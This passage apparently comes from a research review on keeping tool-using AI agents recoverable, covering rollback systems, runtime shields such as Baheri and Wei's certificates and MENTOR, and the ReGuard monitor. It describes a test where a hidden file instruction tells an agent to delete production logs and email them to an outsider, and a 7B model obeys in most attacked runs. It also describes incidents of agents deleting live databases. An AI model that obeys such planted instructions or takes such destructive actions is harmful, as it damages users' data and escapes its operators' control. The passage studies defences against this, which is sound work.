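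Suppose an agent has compared hotels, booked one for May and written an itinerary, and the user then moves the trip to June. The booking is the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, so the agent should return to the point just before it. The agent cancels the booking and rewrites the itinerary but keeps the comparison. Zhai and colleagues prove that this choice minimises compensation and wasted work, assuming that both increase the further back the agent goes. In tests with simulated tools, the results were about as good as starting again, which threw away 14.6 times as many steps.

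They conclude that a better model cannot reduce the cost of actions already taken, which follows from how they define the classes. Their measure of a task's difficulty, the share ρ of available tools that are read-only or reversible, is weaker. They state that a run of n steps contains on average at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. This holds only if the fraction of steps that use irreversible tools is at least 1 − ρ. For example, an agent with ten tools, one of which sends email, may never send an email.

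Cutting the transcript also doesn't fully reset an agent that keeps notes between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found much more research on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from bad entries. A mistaken note can survive in a summary after someone deletes the original.

Before undoing anything, an agent has to know what happened. If a payment request times out, retrying is right if the payment failed, but charges the customer twice if it went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The agents completed 83.5% of their tasks under normal conditions. When the network lost the confirmation of a change, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the trials in which they could otherwise do the task. Simple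 retrying duplicated an action in 53.3% of all the trials that used it.

The most effective remedy was to give each request an identifying key and have the server ignore repeats, which makes retrying safe in both cases. These keys raised the success rate for renewing a subscription from 40% to 100%, but only three of the 12 test tasks used services that recognised them. A journal kept by the agent hardly helped (43.9%, compared with 42.8% for simple retrying), because it recorded what the agent had sent and not what the server had done.

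### Searching for an inverse before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a way to undo an agent's action before allowing it. A human expert first writes down which tools can reverse or compensate for which others, and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a change, the system searches this list for a sequence of inverse actions and checks the conditions against the current database.

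In POLAR, each inverse step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the expert's confidence in it. Compensation scores w(1 − loss), so a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 give 0.81. Irreversible actions and those with outside effects score 0. The sequence gets its lowest step score, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, while the two strongest scored lower. Five of the six models did worse in the shop, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, and one model's score there fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Customers who ask for a return want it to go through even if it can't be reversed.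 The safety games described earlier would allow an irreversible action as long as the agent could still avoid failure afterwards, whereas POLAR requires a way to undo the action.

The search may add nothing to the benefit. In one comparison, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline list contains none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. They acknowledge that the results do not establish an advantage over cautious refusal. POLAR also never carries out the inverse sequences it finds, so nobody has tested whether they work.

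### Checkpoints and rollback

Another approach lets the agent make mistakes and then return to a saved state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's transcript and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. A stuck agent can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the transcript and files together and adds the note.

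Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks. One involves removing leaked passwords from a repository and recovering coworkers' lost work, which survives only in old commits that no branch points to. If the agent cleans the repository before recovering that work, the work is permanently lost. With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When it restored only the transcript and not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without rewinding. This is probably because the agent then believed the files were still in their earlier state.

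In another test, the researchers resumed each of 50 stuck runs twice from the same state. Agents completed 8% of the tasks when they could only continue and 30% when they could rewind. Every task has a known solution from its starting state, so a policy that can rewind to the start can always still succeed, as long as nothing outside the workspace matters. The 70% of runs that failed even with rewinding had reached a policy-relative point of no return.

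In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a separate reviewer to decide when to go back and to pick the latest checkpoint before the cause of the failure. The agent keeps lessons from the abandoned attempt, but any observation that depended on an undone action must be checked again. For example, if the agent picked up a key and the rollback put the key back, the agent may remember where the key is but must not assume that it has it. The method improved average success by up to 6.57 percentage points.

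STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repairs faults in cloud systems. It groups up to 20 commands into a transaction, records the state beforehand and measures severity by adding up alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. It keeps the changes if severity is no higher after the transaction, and undoes them otherwise. In one example, a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the rollback returns it to 15. STRATUS rejects commands that it cannot undo or replaces them with ones that it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

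Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between transactions never exceeds its initial level. The proof assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly, even after a crash, and that only one agent makes changes at a time. But a cloud service's customers keep making changes, and they experience whatever happens during a transaction. The severity measure doesn't include lost data, so if a destructive command got past the filter without causing an alert, STRATUS would keep the result. Chen and colleagues say that their filter may miss some destructive actions and that perfect undo is still hard to achieve in practice.

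The reported success rates instead measure how often STRATUS fixes the fault. It fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. *SREGym* (2026) later tested STRATUS using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without distracting noise in the system. STRATUS fixed 61.1% of faults in one condition and 78.5% in the other.

*L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, specifies the most that an undo can achieve for each type of action. It saves a file's old contents before every write, so it can restore the file. It can also reverse a local Git commit for the agent, but it can't take back what others have already seen. Sending commits to another server can't be undone, so the runtime limits which servers the agent may send them to.

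| System | What it does | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR | Blocks changes for which it finds no good enough inverse | Anything, because it never runs the inverse |
| AgentRewind | Restores workspace files and the agent's transcript | Network requests and effects on outside services |
| STRATUS | Restores cloud settings and resources after an unsuccessful repair | Some application data and outside interactions |
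| L3M | Restores files and local commits | Anything sent to or seen by others |

### Moving the point of no return

A backup gives the controller another move, and a state that was doomed without the backup is no longer doomed if that move leads from it to a safe state. In the database migration example above, a three-day backup moved the point of no return from the deletion to the last day on which a restore could still start. If a provider keeps deleted data for time W and restoring it takes time R, the restore must start within W − R of the deletion.

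Railway changed W after the PocketOS incident. Volumes deleted through its website could already be restored for 48 hours, but the agent's call went through a route without that delay. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now applies the delay to every route. If an agent deletes a database at six on Friday evening and the staff notice at nine on Monday morning, though, 63 hours have passed and the 48-hour window has closed. Replit now keeps seven days of history for live databases on its Core plan, which would be long enough.

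The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach, as the provider's own snapshot was at PocketOS. After Lemkin's loss, Replit instead separated development databases from live ones and restricted the agent to development databases by default. This change is meant to stop the agent from deleting live data, which a longer window would not have done.

Backups don't help once a confidential file has reached an outsider. Such actions have to be delayed before they take effect, for example by holding an outgoing email for ten minutes so that somebody can cancel it. So engineers can choose where many points of no return lie. An estimate based on an agent's past runs holds only for the backups and delays in place during those runs. If a provider lengthens its undo window from two days to seven, the estimate can become out of date even though the agent hasn't changed.

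## Can harmful tool calls be ruled out before the agent runs?

Backups and delays help after an agent has made a bad call. A shield tries to stop the call itself, which requires a model of what each call can lead to. Two papers from October 2026 obtain such a model without equations of motion. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) estimates it from the logs of earlier runs, and *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) derives it from a written manual. Both methods run mostly before the agent starts.

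### Reducing a transcript to a few facts

A transcript can grow without limit, so a program cannot treat every possible transcript as a separate state. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, called *predicates*, which an engineer chooses for the application. Their test environment is a simulated file system with four predicates: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it has write access, whether it has confirmation for the change it wants to make, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. Each combination of answers is a state, so there are 16 states. The actions are types of tool call, such as "read", "delete" and "send", plus HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the run.

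The method makes four assumptions:

1. The current facts and the next action determine the probability of each possible next state. The rest of the transcript adds nothing, although the agent may use all of it to choose the action.
2. Harm is permanent. Unsafe states are *absorbing*, which means that the system never leaves one.
3. Halting is always safe. From every state that is not already unsafe, HALT leads with certainty to a safe final state.
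4. The environment responds in the same way to every agent.

The fourth assumption lets one calculation cover models that do not exist yet. It is reasonable for a file system, which deletes a file no matter who sends the command. But it holds only if the facts or the action types record everything that matters about a call, such as the file's path.

### A bound that covers every agent

Baheri and Wei's shield is a list D(s) of the actions it permits in each state s, always including HALT. Suppose first that the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of each next state are known. The highest probability of harm within k steps is then

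V₀(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, otherwise 0

V_k(s) = max over a in D(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′)

with V fixed at 1 in unsafe states and at 0 after a halt. The calculation for Markov decision processes described earlier chose the action that best avoids failure. Here the maximum picks the most harmful action that the shield permits. No agent that obeys the shield can do worse, even one that an attacker has taken over, so the bound needs no information about how the agent works.

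In practice, nobody knows the probabilities. Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs by counting the outcomes of each state–action pair, which they call a row. The agents that produced the logs chose their actions in response to earlier results, so the number of visits to a row depends partly on chance, and the usual error formulas do not apply. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a sample size n₀ for each row before looking at the logs, use the first n₀ visits and discard the rest. If a row has fewer than n₀ visits, the calculation allows any probabilities for its possible outcomes, which the engineer has to list in advance.

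For a row with k possible outcomes, out of R rows in total, the true probabilities lie within a distance

β = √( (2 / n₀) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) )

of the measured ones. This holds for all rows at once with confidence 1 − δ. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences, so it counts any probability that moves from one outcome to another twice. The true probability of a harmful outcome can therefore exceed the measured one by up to β/2. At every step, the calculation moves this much probability to the most dangerous outcomes, and the result is an upper limit on V, which Baheri and Wei call a certificate.

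Suppose there are 100 rows with two outcomes each, 1,000 samples per row and a confidence level of 95%. Then β = √(0.002 × ln 4,000), or about 0.13, so up to 0.064 of probability can shift between the outcomes at each step. If one outcome is harmful, the certificate has to allow a 6.4% risk even if no harm occurred in any of the 1,000 samples. Over ten such steps, the permitted risk reaches 49%. Reducing this shift to 0.001 per step, or about 1% over ten steps, takes about 4 million samples per row and more than 400 million overall. Counting can therefore show that harm is infrequent, but hardly that it is very rare. To get a low bound, the shield has to forbid the actions that might cause harm.

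### Choosing which actions to forbid

A shield that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero but prevents all useful work. Baheri and Wei's program starts with a shield that permits everything, then forbids one action in one state at a time. In each round, it tests removing the most dangerous permitted action from each relevant state, recalculating the risk bound for each removal separately. If no single removal brings the bound within the risk budget, the program makes the one that reduces risk most relative to the usefulness lost. It measures an action's usefulness by how often a reference agent working towards the goal takes it, and it favours removals that leave the goal reachable. In the worst case, only HALT is still permitted at the end, so the program always finds a shield that meets the budget, but not necessarily the least restrictive one.

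Baheri and Wei first tested this on a grid of 49 cells with known probabilities. An agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one without entering a block of nine unsafe cells in the middle, and 16% of its moves slipped. With 12,000 logged runs and a risk budget of 10% over 16 steps, the certified risk was 7.2% and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. An adversary that always chose the worst permitted move entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. The researchers then built shields from 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was always below both the certified risk and the budget. But discarding surplus samples made the shield more restrictive, so it forbade 50.5% of the available state–action pairs, compared with 25.5% if it could have used all the data.

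In the simulated file system, the agent has to get confirmation and then make a change in the production directory. It does harm if it gives itself access to that directory without confirmation and then writes or deletes there, or if it deletes something elsewhere and then sends a message. Baheri and Wei built five shields from logs of 4,000 runs of a careful scripted agent that never did either, and exposed each shield to an adversary.

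| How the shield treats the logs | Certified risk | Harm by the adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes measured frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than ten times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The first shield assigned the hazards a probability of zero because they had never occurred. Baheri and Wei's method treats an action that nobody has tried in a state as maximally uncertain, and forbids it if its listed outcomes could lead to harm. Even with 4,000 samples per row, β/2 is roughly 0.03, so a certificate of zero comes mainly from the lists of possible outcomes rather than from the counts. The method uses these lists here much as the safety game used the arrows in the database migration.

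The researchers then kept the same shield but replaced the scripted agent with small Qwen2.5 language models, in three sizes and at two randomness settings. Including the scripted agent, this made seven controllers with 150 runs each. In 39 of the 150 runs, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them to an outsider. Without the shield, the share of runs that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 runs did. At 95% confidence, the true rate of harm with the shield could still be as high as 2% for any one controller and 0.29% on average.

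The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, carried out the injected instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked runs. The shield blocked the deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the shield raised success from 3.3% to 38.7%. This model tended to change its access permissions before it had confirmation, but it went back for the confirmation when the shield blocked the call and prompted it again. The smallest model always began with a forbidden call and never succeeded, and the system halted it after four refusals in a row. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) similarly reports that simple checks on tool calls can raise task success by preventing unnoticed data changes that would make the task unrecoverable.

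### If halting is always safe, no state is doomed

Under the third assumption, "halt now" avoids failure from every state in this model that isn't already unsafe, so the point of no return is the harmful call itself. Baheri and Wei's method bounds risk but doesn't locate a point of no return, because its value V describes the worst permitted behaviour and can be high in a state from which the agent could still halt safely.

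A calculation that locates one has to use the best action. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use such a value for systems whose probabilities are uncertain. With W fixed at 1 in unsafe states, it satisfies

W(s) = min over a of [ max over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′) ]

where P ranges over all the probabilities that the data allow. If W(s) is 0.2 and the operator accepts a 5% risk, no policy can guarantee to stay within that limit, so the state is doomed at that threshold. If HALT is always available and safe, W is zero everywhere outside the unsafe set.

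Their shield also tracks a risk budget. It permits an action only if the agent can assign a budget to each possible next state so that the average, under the worst-case probabilities, doesn't exceed its remaining budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, on the learned model, this rule allows every safe policy and no unsafe ones, whereas Baheri and Wei's greedy method may exclude some safe policies.

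Without a safe HALT, designers must decide what to do in a doomed state. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a sufficiently safe action always exists, because otherwise no shield meets the requirement. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead permits only actions nearly as safe as the safest one left.

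Whether a real agent can always halt safely depends on what counts as failure. In the database migration, a restore request can still arrive after the agent has deleted an untested original and halted. Baheri and Wei's method can cover this case if the engineer counts the deletion itself as harm. The engineer then has to know beforehand which deletions are irreversible, and the shield would also forbid deletions that a three-day backup makes harmless. On the last day of the backup, halting leads to failure unless the human who takes over starts the restore in time.

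Halting one part of an agent may also leave other parts running. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agentic system, from the model to the power supply, and argues that interrupting it at only one of them doesn't stop the whole system. For example, if an operator stops the model from answering, the program around it keeps running with the tool calls already issued. *HALO* (2026) deals with drones, whose surroundings keep changing while a model writes its response, so its protocol rechecks each action immediately before sending it.

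### An agent that starts in trouble

In some systems, halting is unsafe because something is already wrong. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that controls a simulated power grid with overloaded lines, which stay overloaded if the agent halts. The paper compares several gates that allow or block the agent's next action, using 21 runs in which recovery takes more than one action.

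The strictest gate allowed an action only if the action removed every overload. It rejected the first step of any longer repair, so the grid did not recover in any run. Another gate allowed an action if it raised the total overload by no more than a small percentage. With this gate at its best setting, the grid recovered in nine runs.

SiLR tries each action on a copy of the simulator. It admits the action only if no additional line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%. With this rule, all 21 runs ended in full recovery. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an action would change the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, so a gate based on the total would admit the action, although one overload nearly doubles. SiLR rejects it, and the agent has to propose another action.

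At least one of the runs that stalled under the total-overload gate could still have recovered, because a conventional planning program removed the whole overload from the state where it stalled. The agent could no longer recover under that gate, but a better policy could, so this was a policy-relative point of no return. Zhou and colleagues' results provide little evidence about states from which no policy can recover, because their main benchmark consists of 24 scenarios from which the planner could recover. The planner left some overload in another 252 of the 600 scenarios they generated, and some of those may have been unrecoverable under any policy.

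SiLR's guarantee holds only if the real grid responds as the simulator does. The 5% allowance can also compound, so one overload could grow by 48% in eight steps. Few software agents have a simulator this good. A copy of a mailbox can show that an email would go out, but not what the recipient would do with it.

### Duties and dead ends

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a gate that can block an agent's actions can enforce rules that forbid something, provided it can recognise a violation from the run so far. It cannot enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because once the payment has gone through, the gate cannot reverse it or force the agent to confirm it. Blocking the payment would also stop an agent that would have confirmed it.

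MENTOR, Anand and colleagues' shield, is meant for manuals that contain duties as well as prohibitions. In their main example, a user asks an agent to book a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. Under the manual, the agent must check the distance before any booking, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

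| Step | Agent's proposal | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Book travel | Blocked, with advice to check the distance | No distance check yet |
| 3 | Check the distance | Allowed; the result is 700 km | Flights remain permitted |
| 4 | Book a business-class flight | Blocked, with economy class suggested | No urgent reason |
| 5 | Book an economy flight | Allowed and confirmed | The duty to book is fulfilled |

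MENTOR writes the rules about order in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens before, after or at some point during a run. In simplified form, three of them are:

¬booked W distance_checked

G ( under_500_km → G ¬flight_booked )

F booking_confirmed

The symbol ¬ means "not". W means that the first condition must hold until the second occurs, or for the whole run if it never does. G means "from now on", and F means "at some point before the end". MENTOR applies the rules to each route separately, so a distance check for Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. It sends rules about a call's details, such as the travel class, to a solver that can also find a permitted value to suggest.

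A program turns the temporal rules into a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses its result. Each state of the game records the requirements that remain. The program marks calls that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It also marks calls that help fulfil an open duty. The agent ends the run by calling "done", which is unsafe while the booking is outstanding. Stopping too early is therefore a failure, unlike in Baheri and Wei's model, where the agent can always stop safely.

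A rule that requires an action can doom a run before any violation is visible. Suppose the manual allows only one booking per trip and requires a flight for long distances. An agent that books a train for a long trip has not yet broken either rule, but it can no longer comply with both. The booking is the point of no return, and the violation appears only when the agent tries to finish. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a shield that checks whether the run would still comply after the proposed call. This check catches a call made without the required login, but to catch the train booking it would also have to consider how the run could continue.

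MENTOR's notion of a dead end is narrower than a doomed state in a safety game. Anand and colleagues call a tool call safe if a compliant completion still exists after it. Against a fully hostile environment, the travel task would be doomed from the start, because an airline could reject every booking and the agent could never guarantee a confirmed one. The method therefore has to assume some cooperation from the environment, and completing the task from a state it treats as safe may still depend on luck.

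### What MENTOR achieved

MENTOR has two versions. One sends the agent a message with the violated rule and a suggested call. The other changes next-token probabilities as the model writes, making forbidden calls impossible and useful ones more likely. Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed on the two AgentOrca domains, first without a shield and then with the message version.

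| Agent | Banking | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 → 76 | 0 → 85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37 → 80 | 23 → 92 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33 → 80 | 15 → 82 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82 → 90 | 87 → 92 |

The gains were smaller on MANTRA, a benchmark with four domains. GPT-5.4 mini improved in all four, for instance from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 55% to 64% on airline tasks, but its change from 23% to 26% on retail tasks is within the statistical error. The size of some gains is also uncertain because the paper gives different unshielded results for the same agent and domain. For Qwen3 8B on company operations, it gives both 45% and 28% without the shield, and about 62% with it.

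Weak models often ignored the advice. In a domain about treating patients, Llama 3.1 8B passed 9% of tasks with the message version and 42% with the token version. In one task, the agent had to check the inventory before giving a patient food. With the message version, it kept repeating the blocked call, and the run ended with the patient untreated. The token version prevented the agent from writing that call, so the agent checked the inventory and completed the task.

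Shields that only block can create this kind of deadlock. AgentSpec, a rule language introduced in *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025), blocked a forbidden business-class request in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and five runs ended without a booking. On another booking, DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, wrongly required user confirmation and blocked 50 calls in a row. Blocking can also cause harm. Ray ran 389 tasks containing attacks, each with and without a gate. In 34 tasks the attack succeeded only without the gate, but in five it succeeded only with it. Baheri and Wei's bound covers an agent's reactions to being blocked, because it holds for every sequence of permitted calls.

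On the third benchmark, SOP-Bench, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 29% to 61% for patient intake and from 46% to 63% for customer service. Anand and colleagues leave these scores out of their main results because the benchmark does not check the details of a tool call. An agent could look up a patient's insurance status, register the patient with a contradictory one, and still pass. This happened in 68% of the passing patient-intake runs by the unshielded Qwen3 8B and in none of those with the message shield.

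The experiments enforced duties only up to a limit. On MANTRA, MENTOR stopped blocking "done" after 25 tool calls even if duties were still open, and the run ended after 40 calls in any case. These limits keep an agent from getting stuck on an impossible task, but they also let it finish while violating the manual.

### When the state omits something important

Both shields use a simplified state, so two situations with the same simplified state must be alike in every way that affects safety. If an engineer treated every call that deletes a storage volume as one type of action, thousands of harmless deletions of test volumes would count as evidence that deleting the production volume is safe.

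Baheri and Wei offer a partial test for missing facts. It checks whether the next state still depends on the previous state once the current state and action are fixed. With all four facts about the file system, none of the 15 rows with enough data showed this dependence. When they removed the fact about confirmation, four of seven rows did. They stress that the test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but not that it is adequate. The test covers only situations in the logs and only dependence on the previous state, so it would miss the effect of an event ten steps earlier that left no trace in between.

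They also prove that if the rest of the transcript can change the next-state probabilities by at most η, measured in the same way as β, the bound over T steps rises by at most Tη/2. For the version without the confirmation fact, the largest measured difference was 0.18, which would add 0.9 over ten steps and make the bound almost useless. Even the version with all four facts had a measured difference of 0.08, which could be due to chance but would add 0.4. To keep the addition over ten steps within the experiment's 5% risk budget, η would have to be at most 0.01.

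A program might learn which facts to keep. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) judges a compressed state by whether the agent still performs its task as well as with the full history. A state that passes this test may still omit facts a shield needs, because the agent could finish a migration equally well without remembering that a backup expires tonight. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to group the steps of recorded runs into states, and *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small state machines from such runs. Both produce models of what agents usually do, and a model built only from observed runs contains no path to a hazard that no run has entered. The shield that took measured frequencies as exact failed because of the same omission. Baheri and Wei leave learning the facts to future work and advise choosing them with one set of logs and certifying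 the shield with another.

### Wrong translations and unlisted outcomes

MENTOR's state comes from a translation of the manual, and that translation may be wrong. One language model translates the rules, a second writes test runs and labels them as compliant or not, and a third settles disagreements. If the first two models make the same error on an ambiguous sentence, the test runs cannot reveal it. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the models is some evidence of a correct translation but not proof. They add that human experts also find such translations difficult, and they expect the process to become more reliable as models improve.

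The choice of translator made a large difference. Qwen3 8B passed 64% of the operations tasks in all three runs when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, and 34% when Qwen3.8 wrote them. An older test of AgentSpec suggests that translators omit rules more often than they invent them. For robots in simulated homes and similar settings, rules written by OpenAI's o1 were right in 96% of the cases they flagged but caught only 71% of the hazards.

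A translation error can also block necessary work. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) traces 35 wrongly blocked steps to mistakes in a compiled record of the task. In 15 cases, the record still listed a cancelled step as something the agent had to do first. An automatic check of the record flagged every run with this kind of wrongly blocked step, so some translation errors can be detected before they do damage.

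During a run, MENTOR also depends on a language model, the labeler, to turn requests and written results into facts. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, Qwen3 8B passed 80% of the tasks in the patient domain in three runs out of three. With the same rules but Qwen3.6 as the labeler, it passed 2%. There was no such drop in the retail domain. Anand and colleagues found that a small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels worked nearly as well as GPT-4.1 in most tests.

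Outcomes that nobody listed are harder to guard against. Baheri and Wei state that their guarantee fails if a tool call can have an outcome missing from the engineer's list. The call at PocketOS, for example, deleted a volume and its backups. If an engineer had listed only "volume deleted, backups intact", the shield could have certified that call as recoverable, and the engineer could not have corrected the mistake from logs that contained no volume deletions. Baheri and Wei add that listing too many outcomes is always safe, and that listing every state for every action only about doubled β on their grid. But an engineer who lists harm as a possible outcome of every call gets the 49% bound of the earlier example, or has to forbid nearly everything.

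## Can a model learn to recognise doomed states from text?

The shields of Baheri and Wei and of Anand and colleagues work only after someone has reduced the agent's situation to a few facts or translated a manual into rules. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this step by training a small language model, ReGuard, to read the same text as the agent and estimate whether a failure is still avoidable. If the agent's next action would make the failure unavoidable, ReGuard substitutes its own action. The work first appeared in October 2025, and the proceedings version in July 2026.

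### From a margin to a choice of words

ReGuard uses the value function of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, so it starts from a margin function l. For a car, l is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total. The margin depends only on what happens in the world, so it can be low even when the text sounds harmless.

Let z be the text the agent has seen so far, as the model encodes it. As before, V(z) is negative if every policy fails from there. The value of a single action a is

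Q(z, a) = min { l(s′), E[V(z′)] }, with V(z) = max over a of Q(z, a)

where s′ is the state after the action, z′ is the text that then describes it, and E is the average over possible outcomes.

ReGuard learns Q by reinforcement learning, using Fisac and colleagues' discounted form of this equation with γ = 0.99. A simulator supplies the margin during training, but afterwards ReGuard uses only the text.

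A language model scores each possible next token and normally converts the scores into probabilities. ReGuard's training makes the scores Q-values instead, so each token counts as an action. In the driving and shopping tasks, an action is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. A sentence of advice has many tokens but affects the world only once it is complete, so the method applies no discount between its tokens. When ReGuard writes whole sentences, it adds the safety scores to the original model's scores to keep the text readable.

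The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. To keep the search manageable, training covers only the most likely tokens, which together hold 90% of the original model's probability. A negative value therefore means that no *plausible* answer avoids failure. If the only answer that avoids failure is one to which the original model assigns very low probability, ReGuard's search excludes it.

ReGuard lets the agent's action go ahead if Q(z, a) is above zero. Otherwise ReGuard chooses the action itself, normally the one with the highest Q. The same scores provide both a monitor and a recovery policy, and applying the rule requires no access to the agent's internal workings.

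### A shopping cart worked by hand

In the shopping task, the agent has a budget of $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. The best it can do is remove the dearest items, so with k removals left

V = 50 − (total of the cart without its k dearest items)

At the start, a cart is doomed exactly when removing its five most expensive items still leaves more than $50. Eight books at $17 each cost $136, and removing five leaves $51, so this cart is doomed. One cart in the paper costs more than three times as much but is not doomed. Its seven items cost $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99, a total of $469.89, and removing the five most expensive leaves $31.46.

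An agent based on Llama-3.1-8B failed with this cart:

| Item removed | Removals left | Cart total | Lowest possible total at checkout | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5 | $469.89 | $31.46 | +18.54 |
| $68.50 | 4 | $401.39 | $31.46 | +18.54 |
| $23.95 | 3 | $377.44 | $31.46 | +18.54 |
| $14.47 | 2 | $362.97 | $50.99 | −0.99 |
| $34.00 | 1 | $328.97 | $118.98 | −68.98 |
| $209.99 | 0 | $118.98 | $118.98 | −68.98 |

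The third removal is the point of no return, by 99 cents. The total keeps falling, so the run looks like steady progress until checkout. ReGuard also removed the $14.47 item, but as its first move. That reduced V from 18.54 to 9.06 but did no further harm, because four removals were enough to take out the four most expensive items. The same click can be safe or fatal depending on how many actions are left. ReGuard can take this into account because the page text includes the number of actions remaining. Without that number, it could not learn to tell safe carts from doomed ones, however much it was trained.

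The cart is over budget from the start, so taking the minimum margin over all moments would count every such cart as a failure. The failure set therefore has to be "over budget at checkout", which is also how Pandya and colleagues score the runs.

The test used only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded on seven, and so did GPT-4o without any special training. ReGuard's base model, Llama-3.2-1B, succeeded on five before training, so 150 hours of training on one graphics card added two successes. How good seven out of eight is also depends on how many of the carts could be saved at all.

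### Driving from a written description

The driving task provides better evidence because a conventional program can approximate the right answer. A simulated car travels at a constant 10 m/s and cannot brake. Every half second, the agent reads a description such as "the first obstacle is 26.06 m away" and chooses left, straight or right. The car must reach the end of the track without hitting either of two obstacles or leaving the road.

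For comparison, Pandya and colleagues used the same kind of reinforcement learning to train a "privileged" controller that received the car's exact position and heading instead of text. They also tested larger language models on the same task without training them for it.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged, exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
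| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

Working from text therefore cost about eight percentage points. It also took 66 hours of training, compared with one hour for the privileged controller.

ReGuard's classification of which states could still be saved closely matched the privileged controller's, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.99. It was much worse at predicting whether its own recovery policy would succeed. To test this, the researchers let proposed actions go ahead, then handed control to the recovery policy and recorded whether it recovered. ReGuard had approved 99% of the actions from which the policy recovered, but also 44% of those from which it failed to recover.

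These results are consistent with each other if many of the 44% were states from which a better driver could have recovered. In that case, ReGuard estimates the best policy's point of no return well but fails to detect when it has passed the point of no return for its own policy. The latter matters more for a shield, because ReGuard itself has to carry out the recovery. One remedy is to require a margin above zero before approving an action. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) does this for robot arms to allow for learning errors, but it leads to more interventions.

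A negative value is also harder to interpret here than in the cart. Training uses a "reach–avoid" scheme, which rewards reaching a goal as well as avoiding failure. A state can therefore have a negative value because the car can't reach the end of the track, even if it could avoid a collision.

The comparison with other models is weak evidence of what language models can do now, because those models date from 2024 and 2025. They were also told to answer with a single letter, which left little or no room to work out distances and angles. GPT-4o probably misunderstood the question when it was tested as a monitor. It classified almost none of the safe actions and only 1% of the unsafe ones correctly, so reversing its answers would have produced a nearly perfect monitor.

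### Why a one-step monitor warns too late

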